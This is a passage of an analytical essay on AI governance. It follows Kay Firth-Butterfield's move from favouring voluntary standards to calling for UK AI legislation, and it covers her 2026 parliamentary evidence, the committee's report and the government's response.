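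In his Carnegie Council article, Marchant accepted these results and argued for enforcing soft law indirectly. His model is stem cell research, where the leading journals require authors to show that they followed agreed standards, and scientists comply because they need to publish. Government purchasing could put similar pressure on suppliers, and The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) presents it as a way to promote responsible AI. But Marchant also saw a difficulty particular to AI. Companies readily follow guidelines that make their products work together or improve their reputations. They are much harder to persuade when a guideline would reduce their profits, as in his example of refraining from technology that manipulates people, even though the public most needs a rule in such cases.

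By 2026, regulators backed some soft law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* counts 32 "comply-or-explain" benchmarks, which an organisation must either follow or justify not following, from bodies with enforcement powers. But the largest group of recommendations in the 20 jurisdictions was purely advisory, with nobody named as accountable. The Forum has no enforcement powers, so its documents can become enforceable only when a regulator or a buyer adopts them.

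The amount of soft law makes this worse. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards from four standards bodies and describes the voluntary efforts as overlapping and competing. A company that wants to look compliant can therefore choose the least demanding standard.

### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethical statements or bodies to appear responsible, or to delay regulation, without changing conduct. It is the hardest of these charges to prove because it requires evidence that a company's reputation benefited and that its behaviour stayed the same. The 2021 primer on AI and human rights supports the charge only indirectly. It found many codes of practice with little accountability behind them, and noted criticism that companies' internal review panels were opaque or ineffective.

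The Forum gives companies opportunities of this kind. A company can pay its membership fee, have its president welcome a new alliance in a press release and take a seat on the steering committee without changing a product. The Forum's page on the alliance gives the number of members and a long list of reports, but no example of a member that changed what it does. An outsider therefore could not tell sincere members from cynical ones, though none of this shows that any particular company joined for appearances.

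Defenders of soft law take the danger seriously. *Soft law 2.0* warns that programmes with no plan for enforcement could look like tools for ethics washing, and admits that industry's use of soft law is "in a state of crisis". It proposes building in incentives from the start, such as independent certification, rankings, labels and monitoring, so that a company's reputation depends on what it does.

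Firth-Butterfield answered that companies should set up ethics advisory boards "and then follow the advice". She thought their customers' worries about AI should be reason enough. But customers can't see whether a company follows its board's advice, and she acknowledged in the same interview that AI had no recognised system of certification. She knew from her panel at Lucid, which did not answer to the chief executive, how much a board's design matters, but telling companies to follow their boards' advice does not make those boards similarly independent.

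The interviewer also asked why companies were slow to put responsible AI into practice. Her first explanation was that they were worried about what regulations would come, and about wasting research money by entering the market too soon. If so, the lack of law was holding back good conduct. A company that doesn't know what the rules will be has a reason to publish principles now and put off the expensive changes, and a statute would remove that reason.

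### Which objections apply to the toolkits

Gleckman objected much less to multistakeholder consultation, in which a group lends governments its expertise, than to multistakeholder governance, in which the group takes over the problem. The British procurement guidelines were a case of consultation, because civil servants worked on the text, the government published it as its own, and ministers could amend or withdraw it at any time. His warnings about sovereignty and the bypassing of the UN therefore don't apply to the guidelines. Nor does the charge of corporate capture in the strict sense, since the companies involved did not control the decision. Those criticisms do apply to the Global Redesign Initiative, and to the Forum's talk in 2018 of "governance beyond government".

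The selection objection does apply to the Forum's international version of the guidelines, which company employees helped to write. A government that adopted that version without its own team to revise it would be taking advice partly from sellers.

Weak enforcement is a fair criticism of all the AI tools. It is least damaging to the procurement guidelines, because a buyer can write their terms into a contract. The board toolkit has no such backing. It is also more open to ethics washing, because a company can announce that its directors use the toolkit and nobody outside the boardroom can check.

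## From "both" in 2021 to a call for legislation in 2026

In the 2021 interview *On Responsible AI*, the interviewer asked Firth-Butterfield whether soft government mechanisms would be enough to regulate AI, or whether hard ones would be better. Her entire answer was "both".

She had already said that the form of governance should depend on risk, so she presumably meant standards for low-risk uses and law for high-risk ones, though she didn't say where the line should fall. In another answer, she said that how much privacy to give up should be "up to each of us", except that one person's doorbell camera films many other people. Better-informed shopping won't protect the neighbours, because they didn't choose to buy the camera. She also mentioned that more than 190 organisations had written AI principles, and took this as a sign of serious problems in how people use AI.

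After leaving the Forum in 2023, Firth-Butterfield started a consultancy, Good Tech Advisory. In a 2025 profile published by the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, she pointed out that OpenAI and Google were trying to build superintelligent AI although the public had never said it wanted any. She asked whether commerce or "we the people and our elected governments" should make that decision, and favored the latter.

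The 2018 argument has no good answer to this question. A standard can help a company build a product more safely, but the companies that want to build superintelligence are badly placed to decide for everyone whether it should exist. She did not go on to propose a ban or a statute, though, and much of the profile is about what organisations can do themselves. She advised them to draw AI principles from their mission statements, teach their staff how AI works and question their AI vendors.

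### Her evidence to Parliament

She went much further on 14 January 2026, as a witness before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament. The committee's transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), is uncorrected, so neither the witnesses nor the members had had a chance to fix mistakes in it. The year on its cover is wrong, and the inquiry page, UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, lists the hearing under 2026.

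The hearing took place during a scandal over people using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images. Firth-Butterfield said the episode showed that "humanity does not behave humanely without help from laws and regulations". She also called the existing human rights rules unfit for AI. This was blunter than anything she said in her 2018 interviews.

Tom Gordon, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked Firth-Butterfield who should be responsible for rules on telling people when AI is in use. She replied that "you would need legislation, a regulator and an ombudsman around AI", and that this was "probably clutching at straws". Her answer seems to cover AI in general, not only disclosure. Her reason was that the population needed protection because it did not understand what its future with AI would look like.

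Several of her other proposals would also require legislation. She wanted developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on, to be held responsible for the damage they cause. She said these developers had a duty of care, and suggested that governments might make insurance compulsory. She also wanted regulators to be able to investigate and impose fines where human rights are at stake. Finally, she wanted regulation to make organisations disclose their use of AI, for example with a line on a job application form. Applicants can't challenge a decision made by software if they don't know that software was used.

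She acknowledged that people were already suing developers for negligence. Her example was an out-of-court settlement between Character.AI, Google and the parent of a child who had apparently killed himself because of a relationship with a chatbot. In 2017 she had expected judges to make most of the law on AI, but a settlement sets no precedent, which is a good reason to want a statute.

### The measures she still recommends to companies

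Firth-Butterfield also gave the committee a long list of "self-governance measures", all of which a company could adopt without any new law. She said she was working on them with companies "all the time". She said organisations should have independent advisory boards that review AI systems before use, and a senior executive responsible for AI. They should write down what performance is acceptable, train their staff, buy carefully, and avoid generative AI where an older kind would do the job. She also wanted them to check their systems continuously rather than from time to time, and to limit what AI agents can do.

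Some of her ideas could be either voluntary or required by law. She spoke of "requirements" for boards to have specialists in responsible AI, but didn't say who would impose them. She also suggested labels for models that the public uses, comparing the idea to the Forum's Smart Toy Awards, which manufacturers could choose to enter, and to food labels, which are required by law.

A later exchange about training showed the main weakness of the voluntary list. Baroness Kennedy raised the case of a police chief who was about to lose his job after relying on AI-generated information about a football match that never took place. Firth-Butterfield said everybody should learn to doubt AI systems' answers. She said this training was happening in a number of very large companies "where they understand the risk to their business", but she didn't know whether senior police officers got any. A company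 trains its staff when mistakes cost it money, but a voluntary scheme gives it much less reason to do so when the mistakes harm someone else, such as a suspect or a patient.

She also told the committee, without giving a source, that most foundation models have "up to 60% hallucinations", meaning invented or false answers, and that the rate does not fall as the models improve. Error rates vary enormously with the model and the task, so a single figure for most models means very little, and the claim that the rate does not fall is much too strong. Her underlying worry is still reasonable, because if a hospital's AI puts a false statement into a patient's record, another system may later read the record and treat the statement as fact.

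Her consultancy sells advice of this kind. She told the committee that she earns her living from thought leadership, education, and seats on boards and advisory boards, and that her clients include more Fortune 500 companies than might be expected. She had also published a book on the Monday of that week. In 2025 she had been writing one with the working title "Co-Existing with AI". Requiring boards to appoint specialists in responsible AI would create more work for people like her. Legislation might also create work for them, since companies pay for help in complying with it, so her commercial interest does not clearly favour either voluntary measures or law. She disclosed her sources of income at the start, and the proposals have to be judged on their merits in any case.

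### How compulsory insurance and a reporting duty would work

Firth-Butterfield called compulsory insurance "maybe the fastest way of slowing down" while people think about human rights. A government would require insurance to use AI, at least for risky purposes, and let insurers set the price. Insurers would charge more for dangerous systems and could refuse to cover the worst.

Suppose an insurer expects an employer's hiring software to produce one successful discrimination claim of £2 million every 20 years. The insurer needs £100,000 a year from that employer to cover the claims. If an independent audit would halve the risk, the insurer can cut the premium by up to £50,000, and a £30,000 audit pays for itself. Marchant had suggested in 2019 that insurers could demand good AI practice from their customers. Firth-Butterfield's version is stronger because the customers would have to buy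 the insurance.

The insurance scheme has some serious problems. An insurer only pays for harm that somebody can be liable for, so the scheme needs clear liability law first. If rejected applicants never learn that software rejected them, few will sue, so the insurer will expect few claims and the discriminatory software will be cheap to insure. Actuaries also need records of past losses, and hardly any exist for new kinds of AI. If thousands of businesses rely on the same foundation model, one fault could lead to claims from all of them at once, the kind of risk insurers most dislike.

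It also matters who has to buy the insurance. Firth-Butterfield raised it straight after the developers' duty of care, but she described it as insurance "for the use of AI". If users had to buy it, a small employer would be paying for faults in a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

Her other idea was a duty to report, modelled on the Modern Slavery Act, which Parliament passed in 2015 while she was working on human trafficking. Section 54 requires businesses that operate in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a statement each year of what they have done to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. The board must approve the statement and a director must sign it. An AI version might make companies list the systems they use to make decisions about people, the tests they ran and the complaints they received.

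This would help outsiders tell whether a company has done anything, a problem the Forum's board toolkit left open. Campaigners, investors and journalists could compare a company's statement with its behaviour. But under the 2015 Act, a company can comply by stating that it took no steps at all. The government can ask the High Court to order a company to publish, but the section contains no fines. If Parliament copied it closely, companies would have to describe their conduct but the conduct itself would remain voluntary, so the old objection about weak enforcement would still apply. The duty would work better if a regulator could check the statements and fine companies for false ones.

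### The committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee observed that existing UK laws apply mainly when someone uses an AI system, which leaves the responsibility with users rather than designers. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop the release, and developers work with the government's AI Security Institute only voluntarily.

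The bill would sort AI systems by risk. Anyone who designs, develops or deploys them would have to take care to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, and high-risk systems would need approval in advance. Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. The regulator would set codes of practice, take complaints and punish wrongdoing.

Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee made 20 formal recommendations. It wanted to ban some practices, including inferring people's emotions, and very powerful systems that risk "widespread and very serious harm", such as superintelligence able to evade human control. On superintelligence, the committee went further than Firth-Butterfield, who had told the IAPP only that the public and its governments should make the decision.

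Her evidence and the report share many proposals, including a statutory regulator, disclosure and more responsibility for developers. The committee's summary omits compulsory insurance, and its proposed regulator would do part of an ombudsman's job by acting as the central contact for people's concerns. But the overlap is poor evidence that she persuaded the committee, because it held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions, and the other two witnesses on her panel wanted similar things. Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit designing safer AI, asked for laws requiring independent audits. James Drayson of Locai Labs, a British AI company, wanted an independent body with access to developers' training data.

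According to Rijo, the committee recommended that Parliament put broad principles into the statute and leave the details to codes of practice, which are quicker to update. That would meet much of Firth-Butterfield's 2018 complaint about slow laws and keep a place for the kind of standards she favoured at the Forum, though a regulator would now back them.

### The government's response

The government had until 14 November 2026, two months, to respond. Three days after that deadline, ten campaigners and academics complained to the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that no response had appeared. Ministers had promised legislation on the most powerful AI models in July 2024, but there was still no AI Bill by early December 2026.

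The government's statements on AI were nevertheless moving in the committee's direction. Two days after the report came out, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a government spokesperson who said nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient". On 12 October, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the country could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of advanced AI.

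That month the government also proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That would be quite strong binding regulation, but it would not replace the committee's bill, because powers in a cyber security law are unlikely to help a job applicant rejected by biased software.

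The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee became the second committee to add to the pressure when it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The MPs listed gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, mandatory incident reporting, and liability and redress. They warned that AI would not spread through the economy if people did not trust it, an argument Firth-Butterfield had used in 2018 in favour of standards.

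According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek common international safeguards before introducing its own AI law. An international agreement would be worth having for the most powerful models, which cross borders easily. But waiting for one is a weak reason to delay a rule that British employers must tell applicants when software is judging them, since Parliament could pass that on its own.

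By December 2026 the EU had its AI Act, and a number of US states had binding AI laws. Firth-Butterfield told the IAPP in 2025 that about a third of the states had some kind of AI legislation. In 2018 she had preferred standards partly because they were faster, but the EU Act took only about three years from proposal to adoption, less than the five that the IEEE had allowed for its AI standards. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, which makes it closer to what she recommended in 2018. She also told the IAPP that the conversation about AI governance had really grown after the EU created its Act and ChatGPT took off, so by her account a law did at least part of what she had once hoped standards would do.

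### Did she change her mind?

Arguably, she only changed her emphasis. In 2017 and 2018 she already accepted some need for law, particularly to protect vulnerable people, and once presented the Forum's pilots as a step towards it. In 2026 she still recommended boards, training, careful purchasing and labels, and she presented the Smart Toy Awards as a model to follow. Her worry about public trust had hardly changed in eight years.

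Her audience had also changed. In 2018 she was explaining the work of an organisation that writes voluntary frameworks. In 2026 she was answering questions from legislators who wanted ideas for legislation, a setting in which most people would talk more about law.

But it is hard to explain everything as a change of emphasis. Around the end of 2018 she described government purchasing rules to WIPO as "a softer alternative to regulation". In 2026 she asked for legislation, a regulator and an ombudsman, with voluntary measures as an addition to regulation rather than an alternative. The exception for vulnerable people had also widened to cover more or less everyone, because she now thought that the population as a whole did not understand what was coming.

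She seems to have changed her mind about whether voluntary measures could be enough without law, while still believing they are useful. She did not explain the change to the committee or mention that she had once preferred standards. The Grok scandal, ChatGPT and her departure from the Forum can't fully explain the change, because she had already answered "both" in 2021, before any of them.
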